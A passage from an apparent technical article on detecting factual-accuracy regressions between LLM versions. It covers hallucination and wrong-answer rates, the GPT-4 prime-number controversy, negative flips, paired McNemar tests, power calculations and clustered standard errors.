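| | Accuracy | Hallucination rate (wrong ÷ all not fully correct) | Wrong-answer rate (wrong ÷ all questions) | Penalised score at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 0 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | −10 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 57% | 86% | 37% | 20 |

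If the figures are right, the hallucination rate rose from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 while the share of all questions answered wrongly fell by 12 points. GPT-5.5 gave fewer false answers because it knew more, but it abstained even less often on the questions it couldn't answer correctly. Its 86% hallucination rate is a share of those questions only. Live in the Future treats it much like a share of all questions, dividing it by the 57% answered correctly and reporting about 1.5 false answers for every right one. When both figures are shares of all questions, the ratio is 37/57, or about 0.65.

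The same website gives hallucination rates of 36% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Its accuracy figures for both models are approximate and identical to their scores on a different index, so they may be a copying error. Without reliable accuracy figures, we can't calculate the wrong-answer rates. Anthropic's more recent reports on Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 show the same pattern as o3, with each model giving more right answers and more wrong ones than the model before it.

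SimpleQA has become too easy for models that can search. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*, GPT-5 with reasoning and web search scores 95.1%, which is close to the highest score possible given a 3% error rate in the questions. A developer can still use SimpleQA to test what a model has stored, but only with search switched off.

The article describes a harder test, HalluHard, which researchers in Switzerland and Germany published in February 2026. It has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming, and a second model adds two follow-up questions to each. The graders check whether each cited source exists and whether it supports the claim. The Decoder doesn't give the denominator of the hallucination rate. It is probably the number of claims, not questions, because the graders check individual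 claims. The rates therefore shouldn't be compared with those from SimpleQA.

| HalluHard hallucination rate | Without web search | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about 60% | about 30% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 53.8% | 38.2% |

The original GPT-5 had a rate of 71.8%, so newer versions do better here. Reasoning usually helped, but longer reasoning didn't always help more, because models that reasoned for longer wrote more detailed answers with more claims that could be false. OpenAI had described o3 similarly. A test that grades one short answer per question can't measure this effect or what happens later in a conversation. Outside programming, hallucination rates rose with each turn, and between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references from the first turn reappeared in later ones.

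In a separate experiment with 350 short questions, HalluHard compared how models respond to invented things and to real but obscure ones, such as rarely cited papers and artworks in local galleries. Models tended to abstain on the invented items but hallucinate about the obscure ones. The paper suggests that a few fragments in the training data are enough to prompt an answer but not to get it right. A developer who tests abstention only with made-up names could therefore approve an update that has started to guess about real but little-known people.

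## Commercial model updates: a false alarm and hidden losses

As with o1 and o3, outside researchers can't tell whether reinforcement learning caused a change between two versions of a commercial model. They can only speculate from their own tests, as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* explains. Those tests still show that comparisons are easy to misread. A score can collapse because a model has changed its default answer on an unbalanced test, and an average can hold steady while the model starts getting many questions wrong that it used to get right.

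### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. One task was to say whether a number is prime. In the first preprint, GPT-4's accuracy on 500 numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and news outlets asked in headlines whether ChatGPT was getting dumber.

All 500 numbers in the original test were prime. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor criticised this in AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* and tested the same models on 500 composite numbers. GPT-4's March version almost always answered "prime", and its June version almost always answered "composite". GPT-3.5 switched in the opposite direction. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that all four versions were guessing. In one reply, the March GPT-4 listed the divisors it needed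 to check, then gave an answer without checking them.

On a list of primes, a model that always answers "prime" scores 100% and a model that always answers "composite" scores 0%. Both score 50% on a list with equal numbers of primes and composites. Switching from always answering "prime" to always answering "composite" therefore lowers accuracy by 100 points on the first list but doesn't change it on the balanced list. More generally, if a model answers "prime" with probability q whatever the number, its expected accuracy on the balanced list is q/2 + (1 − q)/2 = 50%.

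Chen and colleagues later added composites to the test. In the version published in 2024, GPT-4's accuracy falls from 84% in March to 51% in June. The June score is about what a model would get by always giving the same answer on a balanced list. The March score is well above that, probably because these composites were easier than the ones Narayanan and Kapoor had used. Chen and colleagues' examples include 16450 and 9175, whose last digits show that they are divisible by 5. Narayanan and Kapoor had used only products of two primes and excluded factors below 30, so the last digit didn't help identify a composite.

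About two thirds of the composites between 1,000 and 20,000 end in an even digit or a 5. If the test drew its composites evenly from that range, a model could call those numbers composite and everything else prime, and get all the primes and 67% of the composites right, for an average of 84%. The March replies are consistent with such a rule, since GPT-4 recognised composites divisible by 2 or 5 but mistook 4323, which is divisible by 3, for a prime. The match with the March version's overall score of 84% may be a coincidence, but that score is still weak evidence that it could test for primes.

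The finding that survived the criticism is that GPT-4 had become worse at following instructions. Chen and colleagues also asked it how many "happy numbers" lie in a given interval. (A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1.) These are GPT-4's scores on 500 such questions:

| | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Without a request to reason step by step | 27.0% | 32.0% |
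| With the request | 83.6% | 35.2% |

The June version ignored the request and gave only a number. Its average reply shrank from more than 2,000 characters to 10. When the prompt left out the request, the June version did no worse than the March version. It scored 5 points higher, but that difference is only 1.7 standard errors. GPT-4 had stopped doing the working that produced its high score, though the test can't show whether a different prompt would have restored that working. In a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) said there was no evidence of lost capability.

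A formatting change caused another false alarm. On 50 programming problems, the share of GPT-4's programs that ran as submitted fell from 52% in March to 10% in June because the newer version put formatting marks around its code. When Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, the June score rose to 70%, compared with 52% for March.

None of these tasks measures factual recall. On the closest one, questions that require combining several pieces of knowledge, GPT-4 improved and GPT-3.5 got worse. A changed habit can still harm customers as much as a lost ability, because prompts and programs built around the old behaviour stop working. But the two problems need different repairs, so the developer has to know which one occurred. For yes-or-no questions, it helps to report accuracy separately for questions whose correct answer is "yes" and those whose correct answer is "no". If one accuracy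 rises about as much as the other falls, the model's default answer has probably changed.

### Sixty answers gained, sixty lost

Conversely, a model can lose correct answers while its average accuracy stays the same. Suppose the old version answers 400 of 1,000 questions correctly. The new version gets 60 of those wrong but correctly answers 60 that the old version missed, so accuracy is still 40%. A paired significance test, which compares the number of gains with the number of losses, finds no difference, even though 12% of the answers have changed from right to wrong or wrong to right.

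Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, call a lost answer a negative flip. In one of their examples, Qwen2.5 correctly names the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth and Qwen3 names the howler monkey. They divide the number of negative flips by the number of questions the old version got right. For the 60 negative flips above, this gives 60/400, or 15%. As a share of all questions, the loss is 6%.

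If users ask much the same mix of questions as the test, they get as many right answers as before. But the losses may be concentrated in one subject. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 questions are about medicine, and the updated model gets 40 of them wrong that it used to get right, and 10 right that it used to get wrong. For a company that sells a medical assistant, accuracy falls by 15 points, even though it rises by nearly 4 points in the other subjects and is unchanged overall.

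Wrong answers can also increase while accuracy stays the same. If the model now gives wrong answers to the 60 questions it lost, and had previously abstained on the 60 it gained, the wrong-answer rate rises by 6 percentage points.

Some flips happen by chance, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Chen and colleagues checked for this with an opinion survey. GPT-3.5's answers to 27% of the questions changed between March and June, whereas two runs of the same version disagreed on 2.8% (March) or 7.0% (June). Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calls this the closest published counterpart of his null test, which compares two samples from one unchanged model. In the example with 120 flips, a developer would want to know how many flips appear between two runs of the old version.

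### Fifty answers to every question

Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, separated lasting changes from chance by asking every question 50 times. They compared GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol through OpenAI's interface for business customers, changing only the model's name. Of their 900 questions, 500 came from SuperGPQA, a test of graduate-level knowledge, 300 from IFBench, a test of following instructions, and 100 from a set of olympiad maths problems.

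Suppose the old version answers a question correctly 45 times out of 50 and the new one 35 times. Fisher's exact test calculates how often randomly dividing the 80 right and 20 wrong answers into two groups of 50 would produce a split at least this uneven. That happens about 2.3% of the time, so the drop would count as statistically significant at the usual 5% threshold if this were the only question tested.

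With 500 questions, up to 25 unchanged ones could pass that threshold by chance. Xu and Wu therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which tightens the threshold so that on average no more than 5% of the flagged questions are false alarms. In the first SuperGPQA comparison, the threshold works out at about 0.7%, so the question in the example would count as inconclusive. Xu and Wu also required a change of at least 20 percentage points in a question's share of right answers. These are the results, with the change in average accuracy in percentage points:

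| Update | Test | Average | Reliably improved | Reliably regressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 → 5.5 | SuperGPQA | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Maths | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | IFBench | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 → 5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Maths | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.4 → 5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| | Maths | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% |
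| | IFBench | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% |

The SuperGPQA average rose with both updates, but accuracy fell reliably on 25 of the 500 questions in the first and 22 in the second. The models never refused any of these questions, and at most 1.5% of their replies were in an unusable format, so nearly all the losses are correct answers replaced by false ones. On the 57 medical questions, average accuracy fell by 3.2 points from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, while the overall average rose. With so few questions, that drop could be chance, but a medical company would have reason to run more tests.

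To check the procedure, Xu and Wu built a permutation null. For each question, they pooled the 100 answers and shuffled the labels showing which version gave each one. They repeated the whole analysis on 1,000 such shuffles, and in at least 95% of them it flagged no questions. This is only mildly reassuring, because the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is designed to flag nothing at least 95% of the time when nothing has changed. When some changes are real, it still allows a few false alarms, perhaps about 20 of the 457 changes that Xu and Wu count across the nine comparisons.

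The percentages don't apply to other tests. Xu and Wu chose tests with many questions that the models answered correctly only some of the time. They rejected MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, because only 2 of the 30 questions they tried met this condition. A test on which the models get most questions always right or always wrong should show fewer changes. On the other hand, the 20-point minimum excludes small losses, even if they affect many questions.

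Format also accounts for nearly all of the 3.9-point fall on IFBench from GPT-5.5 to Sol, which shrinks to 0.04 points when the grader tolerates small deviations. The fall is close to a false alarm for a person reading the answer, but the 3.9-point figure is the relevant one when a program has to read the output.

Asking each question 50 times is expensive, and the study needed 135,000 replies. To see what a single run would have shown, Xu and Wu randomly drew one answer per model for each question. Across the nine comparisons, 175 questions went from right to wrong, but only 87 of these had reliably regressed. The full data contained 202 reliable regressions, so the single run missed 115. Some of the other 88 apparent losses may be real but too small to classify. Even so, a single run is a poor guide to which answers a product has lost.

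### The reliable-change index

Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, used only ten answers per question and a measure from clinical psychology. Therapists use the reliable-change index to judge whether a patient's score has changed by more than measurement error would explain. For a question that the old version answers correctly in a share p_old of attempts and the new version in a share p_new, it is

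$$\text{RCI} = \frac{p_{\text{new}} - p_{\text{old}}}{S_{\text{diff}}}$$

where S_diff is the typical error in such a difference, estimated from how well one half of a model's answers agrees with the other half. A change counts as reliable if the index is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

Cacioli applied this to two pairs of small open models on 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions about physics, law, psychology and economics:

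| Update | Average | Reliably improved | Reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 → 3.1 | +1.6 points | 11.0% | 10.3% |
| Qwen2.5 → 3 | +2.8 points | 15.3% | 12.7% |

Llama lost more answers than it gained in physics, and Qwen did so in law.

The word "reliable" is too strong for some of these changes. Cacioli uses the same standard error of the difference (S_diff) for every question in a pair, and it is small (0.085 for Llama) because most questions get either all correct or all incorrect answers. A change of two answers in ten gives an index of 0.2/0.085, or about 2.4, which counts as reliable. But for a question that a model gets right half the time, the standard error is about 0.22. Even if the model's accuracy on such a question stayed the same, its score would shift by at least two answers in ten about half the time.

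Larger shifts are much harder to dismiss. Among Qwen's changed questions, the median change was 0.9, a shift from almost always right to almost always wrong, or the reverse. For Llama the median was 0.5, and the paper is inconsistent about how many questions changed. The percentages above imply 426, but other figures in the paper add up to 591.

Cacioli also reports a permutation test in which Qwen's 254 losses fall below the null distribution's 95th percentile of 299. This probably shows only that losses didn't outnumber gains, not that the losses are noise. The test seems to have swapped whole sets of ten answers between the versions, which preserves the size of every change and randomises only its direction. Tossing a coin for each of Qwen's 560 changed questions gives a 95th percentile of almost exactly 299. Shuffling individual answers, as Xu and Wu did, is the better test for noise.

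Repeating only the questions a model is likely to start getting wrong after an update would take less work, but these are hard to identify in advance. Sheng and Lu found that low confidence in the old version only partly explains which answers are lost, and no other signal worked best across all tasks and updates. They suggest sending risky questions back to the old version. Their signals require access to a model's internal values, which customers of closed models don't have.

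An update can also introduce new errors in a model used as a grader. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had successive versions of commercial models judge how relevant a text was to a search query, with the same instructions each time. From Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 3.5, agreement with human judges rose on both test sets, but the newer version got wrong 5.7% of the judgments the older one had got right. Keeping the grader fixed therefore includes keeping its model version fixed.

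## Amazon's test for whether a drop is noise

Xu and Wu needed 50 answers per question from each version to find out which answers a model had lost, but one answer per question can be enough to find out whether the model got worse overall. *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for this. The Amazon researchers designed it for compression, which makes a model cheaper to run by storing its numbers less precisely, but it works for any two versions that have answered the same questions.

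### Only flips count

Suppose a model answers 1,000 factual questions before and after an update, and its accuracy falls from 60% to 57.5%. The test starts by sorting the questions into four groups:

| | New version right | New version not right |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 530 | 70 |
| Old version not right | 45 | 355 |

Both versions answered the same 530 questions correctly and missed the same 355, so these 885 questions don't affect the difference between their scores. The whole drop comes from the 115 flips, of which 70 are losses and 45 are gains, for a net loss of 25 questions, or 2.5 points.

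An unpaired comparison uses only the two averages. At an accuracy of a, it estimates the variance of the difference as about 2a(1 − a)/N, where N is the number of questions. But 2a(1 − a) is also the share of questions that would flip if the two versions' right answers were independent. In the example that share is about 48%, while the actual flip rate is 11.5%, so the unpaired standard error of 2.2 points is too large. If the update made no difference overall, the correct variance is the flip rate divided by N, which gives a standard error of 1.07 points.

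### The exact test

If an update has made the model neither better nor worse, a flip is as likely to be a gain as a loss. The number of losses then behaves like the number of heads in a series of fair coin tosses. With b losses and c gains, the chance of getting at least b losses is

$$p = \sum_{k=b}^{b+c} \binom{b+c}{k} \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c}$$

This probability, the p-value, is about 0.013 for 70 losses in 115 flips, so a drop at least this large would be rare if nothing had changed. An unpaired comparison of 60% with 57.5% gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.13, and most developers would dismiss the drop as noise on that basis.

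The statistician Quinn McNemar published the original test in 1947. It used an approximation based on (b − c)²/(b + c) and checked for a change in either direction. Kübler and colleagues calculate the probability exactly and look only for drops, which halves the p-value whenever the score has fallen. The developer has to choose the one-sided test before seeing the results, because testing in whichever direction the scores moved raises the false alarm rate from a nominal 5% to 10%.

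The chance that a model is unchanged after a measured drop depends on how often updates do harm as well as on the p-value, so a p-value of 0.013 doesn't mean that chance is 1.3%. Suppose one update in ten causes a real drop, and the test detects 80% of those but also raises a false alarm on 5% of the harmless updates. On average, 100 updates would produce 8 real alarms and 4.5 false ones, so more than a third of the alarms would be false. How many false alarms a developer can tolerate depends on what an investigation costs.

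### A drop of 0.79 points

Kübler and colleagues tried the test on Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, using 25,282 questions from six benchmarks. In one version, they reduced the precision of the cache, which holds intermediate results for text the model has already processed, from 16-bit to 8-bit. They did the same for the calculations that use the cache, but didn't change the model itself. Accuracy fell from 42.43% to 41.65%, a drop of 0.79 points before rounding.

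The compressed version lost 1,241 answers and gained 1,042. If losses and gains were equally likely, losses would exceed gains by at least this much in about one in 59,000 tests (p = 1.69e-05). Without pairing, the standard error is 0.44 points, so the drop is 1.8 standard errors. That is not significant in the usual two-sided test (p ≈ 0.07) and barely significant in a one-sided test (p ≈ 0.04). The paired test's smaller p-value comes partly from testing in one direction but mostly from the pairing.

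The comparison has one flaw, which is that a software bug forced Kübler and colleagues to run the compressed model's maths problems on one graphics processor, while the original ran on eight. About half of the net loss came from those problems. The conclusion still holds without them, because the compressed model then lost 793 answers and gained 695, which gives a p-value of about 0.006.

A statistically significant drop can still be too small to matter. On the larger Llama-3.3 70B, the same kind of compression lowered the score by 0.29 points (p = 0.025). A developer might well accept that loss for a cheaper model.

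### Changes that should alter nothing

Kübler and colleagues also made changes that in theory shouldn't affect the answers at all. They ran the original model again with the same command, moved it to a single processor, and moved it to older hardware. These are the results next to three compressed versions, with the p-values from pooling all six benchmarks (the next section compares ways of combining benchmarks):

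| Version of Llama-3.1 8B | Lost | Gained | Flip rate | Change in accuracy (points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same command again | 163 | 168 | 1.3% | +0.02 | 0.63 |
| One processor instead of eight | 302 | 305 | 2.4% | +0.01 | 0.56 |
| Older hardware | 327 | 363 | 2.7% | +0.14 | 0.92 |
| 8-bit model | 1,095 | 1,106 | 8.7% | +0.04 | 0.60 |
| 8-bit cache | 1,241 | 1,042 | 9.0% | −0.79 | 0.00002 |
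| 4-bit model | 1,816 | 1,378 | 12.6% | −1.73 | below 0.00001 |

The flips in the first three rows come from rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The model always chose its most probable next word, but when two words are almost equally likely, that small difference can change which one it picks, and the rest of the answer then changes too. Nearly all the flips in the plain rerun were on maths problems.

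Overall accuracy hardly changed, but scores on individual benchmarks changed more. When Kübler and colleagues switched to different software for running the model, its score on IFEval, an instruction-following test, fell by 0.9 points, or five of 541 prompts. They also cite Yuan and colleagues, who found that such changes can shift the accuracy of reasoning models by up to 9%. A developer who compares an old score with a new one from different hardware could easily mistake such a shift for a regression.

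The 8-bit model and the 8-bit cache have almost the same flip rate, but only the cache made the model worse. Kübler and colleagues take a rule of thumb from earlier work that a flip rate of 5% is a warning sign. This rule would have flagged both and missed the drop on the 70B model, whose flip rate was 4.2%. Finding a drop requires comparing the number of answers that went from right to wrong with the number that went from wrong to right.

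### From compression to reinforcement learning

Because reinforcement learning is meant to change a model's answers and compression is meant to preserve them, a reinforcement-learning update should usually flip more questions than the 3–13% typical of compression, though this is an expectation, not a measured result. Cacioli's comparisons of successive Llama and Qwen releases are consistent with it, finding reliable changes on 21% and 28% of questions, but a release involves much more than one round of reinforcement learning.

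In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) counted losses and gains for almost 30 combinations of model and training method. Losses were generally low when training for reasoning started from a pretrained model, but moderate for knowledge questions and large for questions about culture. Harmon and colleagues grouped reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning because the two showed similar patterns, so their results don't give a flip rate for reinforcement learning alone.

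*Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026) followed a reinforcement-learning run that used GRPO on the image-and-text model Qwen3-VL-8B. Accuracy levelled off after about 100 steps, but the number of problems the model had once solved and now got wrong kept rising. If factual questions behave the same way, the flip rate between the old and new versions will grow with the length of the update, even when accuracy doesn't change.

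Multiple-choice tests have extra flips from guessing. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows the answer or guesses at random among k options, and that its guesses before and after training are independent. The share of questions lost through guessing alone is then

$$\frac{(1-a_{\text{old}})(1-a_{\text{new}})}{k-1}$$

Both versions gain the same share from guessing, so it doesn't favour either, but it does add noise. On the two-option TruthfulQA, a model that stays at 85% accuracy would flip 4.5% of the questions by guessing. A model that always picks its most probable answer may repeat many of its guesses, which would lower the true figure. Free-answer tests such as SimpleQA largely avoid the problem because a random guess is rarely right.

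### The smallest drop a test can find

More flips make a drop of a given size harder to detect. The power of a test is the probability that it detects a true drop of that size. Let f be the flip rate. If nothing has changed, the measured drop varies around zero with a standard error of √(f/N), and a one-sided 5% test raises an alarm when it exceeds 1.645 standard errors. If the true drop is δ, the measured drop varies around δ instead, with nearly the same standard error. The power is therefore about

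$$\text{power} = \Phi\left(\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{f/N}} - 1.645\right)$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Power reaches 80% when the bracket equals 0.842, so the minimum detectable drop is

$$\delta_{\min} = (1.645 + 0.842)\sqrt{\frac{f}{N}} \approx 2.49\sqrt{\frac{f}{N}}$$

These are the values in percentage points for a small in-house test, TruthfulQA and SimpleQA:

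| Questions | Flip rate 10% | Flip rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5.6 | 7.9 |
| 817 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| 4,326 | 1.2 | 1.7 |

A developer would need about 6,200 questions to detect a one-point drop at a 10% flip rate, which is more than SimpleQA has. At a 20% flip rate, the developer would need twice as many. The developer can't know the flip rate before the update and has to estimate it from earlier ones. For a long update, 20% is the safer assumption.

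With 200 questions and a 20% flip rate, the test would miss a true drop of 4 points about 65% of the time. A p-value above 5% on a test this small is therefore weak evidence that the update did no harm.

A measured drop can be significant even if it is smaller than the minimum detectable drop. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), a study of systems that answer questions about videos, explains that a test can detect effects below the minimum but will miss them more often. In the example with 115 flips, the minimum detectable drop is 2.7 points, yet the measured drop of 2.5 points was significant. Any measured drop above about 1.8 points would have been close to significance or past it, but the test would detect a true drop of 1.8 points only about half the time.

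Results near the threshold also depend on how one calculates the p-value. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) compared Gemma 7B with Llama 3 8B on 10,042 HellaSwag questions. The gap of 0.46 points had a p-value of 0.049 with McNemar's approximation and 0.054 with the exact test. Kotawala calculated that detecting a gap of that size with 80% power would take about twice as many questions. The calculation uses a two-sided test, which replaces 1.645 with 1.96 and raises the multiplier from 2.49 to 2.80.

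Since only flips carry information, Kübler and colleagues suggest removing questions that are unlikely to flip. They ran Llama ten times on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, with some randomness in its answers, and removed the questions it always got right or always got wrong. The remaining 6,807 questions included 86% of the flips caused by 4-bit compression and 89% of those caused by the 8-bit cache.

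Removing questions whose results stay the same under small random changes saves time, but it is risky for reinforcement learning because training can still change those results. For example, a question on which the old version always abstains would count as one it always gets wrong. Removing that question would discard the evidence that the new version has started to guess. The reduced set also can't be used to estimate how large the drop is for users, because it no longer represents the questions they ask.

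### Wrong answers need their own test

Wrong answers can increase while accuracy stays the same, and the test of accuracy misses this because it counts false answers and abstentions alike as "not right". Suppose another update produces these counts on 1,000 questions:

| | New version right | New version wrong | New version abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 560 | 30 | 10 |
| Old version wrong | 20 | 220 | 10 |
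| Old version abstained | 20 | 30 | 100 |

Accuracy is 60% before and after the update. The model lost 40 right answers and gained 40, so the p-value is 0.54. But the wrong-answer rate rose from 25% to 28%, because the model gained 60 wrong answers and lost only 30. The exact test on these 90 changes gives a p-value of about 0.001.

Running both tests also helps to interpret a fall in accuracy. If the wrong-answer rate rises as well, the model is giving false answers in place of right ones. If the wrong-answer rate falls, the model has become more cautious, as gpt-5-thinking-mini was compared with o4-mini. Running two tests raises the chance of a false alarm. A threshold of 2.5% for each test keeps the overall chance at 5% or less, but makes the minimum detectable drop about an eighth larger.

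McNemar's test doesn't apply to the penalised score, because each question has three possible outcomes (right, wrong or abstained) and the test handles only two. The developer can instead calculate each question's change in points and treat these changes as a single sample. For example, a right answer that becomes wrong counts −(1 + λ), and an abstention that becomes wrong counts −λ. The standard error of the mean change is the standard deviation of these changes divided by √N, where N is the number of questions.

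At λ = 3, the score in the example falls by 9 points with a standard error of 3.4, and the one-sided p-value is 0.004. Ignoring the pairing would raise the standard error to 7.7 points and the p-value to 0.12. At λ = 1, the score falls by 3 points, with a paired p-value of 0.03. Both paired tests are weaker than the separate test of wrong answers, because the score also includes the 40 gains and 40 losses of right answers, which here add only noise. A developer who uses the penalised score should therefore keep the separate test too.

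A permutation test avoids the normal approximation. It swaps the old and new scores on a random set of questions, repeats this, say, 100,000 times, and counts how often the average falls by at least as much as it actually did. Kübler and colleagues used this test on TruthfulQA, with a score that measures how much an answer's wording overlaps with correct reference answers. For a slightly compressed Llama whose score fell by one point, the p-value was 0.0014. It rose to 0.047 when they first reduced each score to pass or fail, because that discards the size of each change. Keeping the full scores made the drop easier to detect, but the drop isn't evidence that the model became less truthful, since a true answer can use different words.

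The bootstrap also gives a confidence interval. It draws 1,000 questions at random from the 1,000 in the test, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, keeps both versions' answers to each question together, and recalculates the difference. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. Miller considers this unnecessary for simple averages, which include the penalised score. It is more useful for accuracy on attempted questions, where the denominator changes with the number of abstentions. If the model answered each question several times, all these methods should use the average for that question rather than counting every answer separately.

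### Questions that belong together

The methods so far assume that the questions are independent. If a test asks several questions about each person, as PersonQA may, an update can flip all the answers about one person together, which makes the ordinary standard error too small.

Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which economists and other social scientists use for the same problem. For a paired comparison, the formula can be written as

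$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_{g}\left(\sum_{i \in g}(d_i - \bar d)\right)^2}$$

where g is a group of related questions, dᵢ is the change on question i, and d̄ is the average change. The formula adds up the deviations within each group before squaring them. If related questions change in the same direction, the sums are large and the standard error grows. If they change independently, the deviations mostly cancel and the result is close to the ordinary standard error.

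Miller found that, with Anthropic's models, the correction tripled the standard error on DROP, which has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. It nearly doubled the standard error on MGSM, which repeats 250 maths problems in ten languages, and added 10% on RACE-H, another reading test. These figures are for one model's score. The correction may be smaller for a difference between two versions, because comparing them already removes some of what related questions share, such as a passage's difficulty.

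For groups of equal size m, the standard error grows by a factor of about

$$\sqrt{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where ρ is the correlation between the changes on two questions from the same group. In the example with 70 losses and 45 gains, suppose the questions come in groups of five and ρ is 0.3. The factor is 1.48, so the standard error rises from 1.07 to 1.59 points and the p-value from about 0.01 to 0.06. The drop is no longer significant at the 5% level. The minimum detectable drop grows by the same factor, from 2.7 points to 4.0.

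Kotawala checked how much this matters on a leaderboard by comparing adjacent pairs among the top ten models on MMLU-Pro. If all 12,032 questions were treated as independent, the benchmark was too small to separate four of the nine pairs with 80% power. Grouping the questions by their 14 subjects raised the number of inseparable pairs to six.

Clustered standard errors become unreliable when there are few groups, and fourteen is not many. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) built 100-question maths tests from ten templates with ten variants each. Scores had a standard deviation of 9.2 points from one such test to the next, compared with 2.7 points when every question had its own template. A bootstrap that resampled whole templates produced 95% intervals that contained the true score only 85% of the time. On coding tasks from just two software projects, the figure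 was 53%.

Qiu corrects for this by estimating ρ from earlier results and widening the ordinary interval by the factor above. On these concentrated tests, the correction brought the share back to between 93% and 98%. He studied single scores on maths and coding, so the figures may not apply to comparisons of factual accuracy. A developer who tests every update on the same questions has the earlier results needed to try the correction.

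### When the question set is small

The standard errors rely on the central limit theorem, which implies that the average of many independent results is approximately normally distributed. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue that this approximation is unsafe with fewer than a few hundred questions. They simulated thousands of tests on models whose true accuracy they had set. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions it did so even less often. Intervals for paired comparisons and intervals based on clustered errors also contained the true value less than 95% of the time.

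The failure is clearest at the extremes. If a model answers all 20 questions correctly, its estimated standard error is zero, and the 95% interval runs from 100% to 100%. The Wilson interval, which uses the variance expected at each possible true accuracy instead of the variance in the sample, runs from 84% to 100%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend it for a single accuracy, along with a Bayesian interval that starts by treating every accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally likely and updates on the results. The Bayesian interval's lower limit here is also 84%.

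This criticism applies less to the exact McNemar test, which doesn't use a normal approximation. Its false-alarm rate stays at or below 5% even on a small test, provided the questions are independent. But it loses power when there are few flips. Four flips can never be significant, because even four losses and no gains give a p-value of 0.0625. With 200 questions and 20 flips, the test needs at least 15 losses. If the true drop is 5.6 points, the value in the table above, it will find that many about 73% of the time rather than 80%. Power depends on the number of flips, not just the number of questions. Even on TruthfulQA, an update with a 2% flip rate would produce only about 16 flips.

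The exact test also doesn't measure the size of the drop. Bowyer and colleagues suggest a Bayesian interval for paired results, because their bootstrap intervals were also too narrow on small tests. A bootstrap interval for the penalised score may likewise be too narrow on one subject with 50 or 100 questions. A Bayesian alternative is to count the questions in each of the nine combinations of old and new outcome, add one to each count, and simulate many sets of true proportions consistent with the totals. Each set gives a change in the penalised score, and the middle 95% of these changes form the interval. The added counts act as nine imaginary questions, six of which change outcome, so they noticeably affect the result when there are only 50 real questions.

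## Testing every checkpoint during training

Besides comparing the model before and after an update, a developer can run the same questions on each checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training). This can reveal a regression before training ends. But neighbouring checkpoints differ little, so the drops between them are small, and each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm.

### Data noise and prediction noise

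Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits chance variation into two parts. Data noise comes from which questions happen to be in the test. Prediction noise comes from the model answering the same question differently each time. Let A be the score on one answer (1 if right, 0 if not), x the question and ε the randomness in the answer. The total variance is then

$$\text{Var}_{x,\varepsilon}[A] = \text{Var}_x\big[E_\varepsilon[A]\big] + E_x\big[\text{Var}_\varepsilon[A]\big]$$

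The first term, the data variance, measures how much the model's chance of being right differs between questions. The second, the prediction variance, measures how much its score varies on the same question. A model that always gets the same half of the questions right and the other half wrong has only data variance, while a model with a 50% chance on every question has only prediction variance. Both have a total variance of 0.25, but repeating the questions gives a more precise score only for the second model.

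The formula also holds for the difference between two versions. Pairing reduces only the data noise, because the two versions' answers to the same question vary independently. Averaging several answers to each question reduces the prediction noise. Wang shows the effect of both remedies on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for typical pairs of models with about 50% accuracy:

| | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for p < 0.05 |
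|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 6 points | 12 points (11 before rounding) |
| Unpaired, averaged | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired | 4 points | 8 points |
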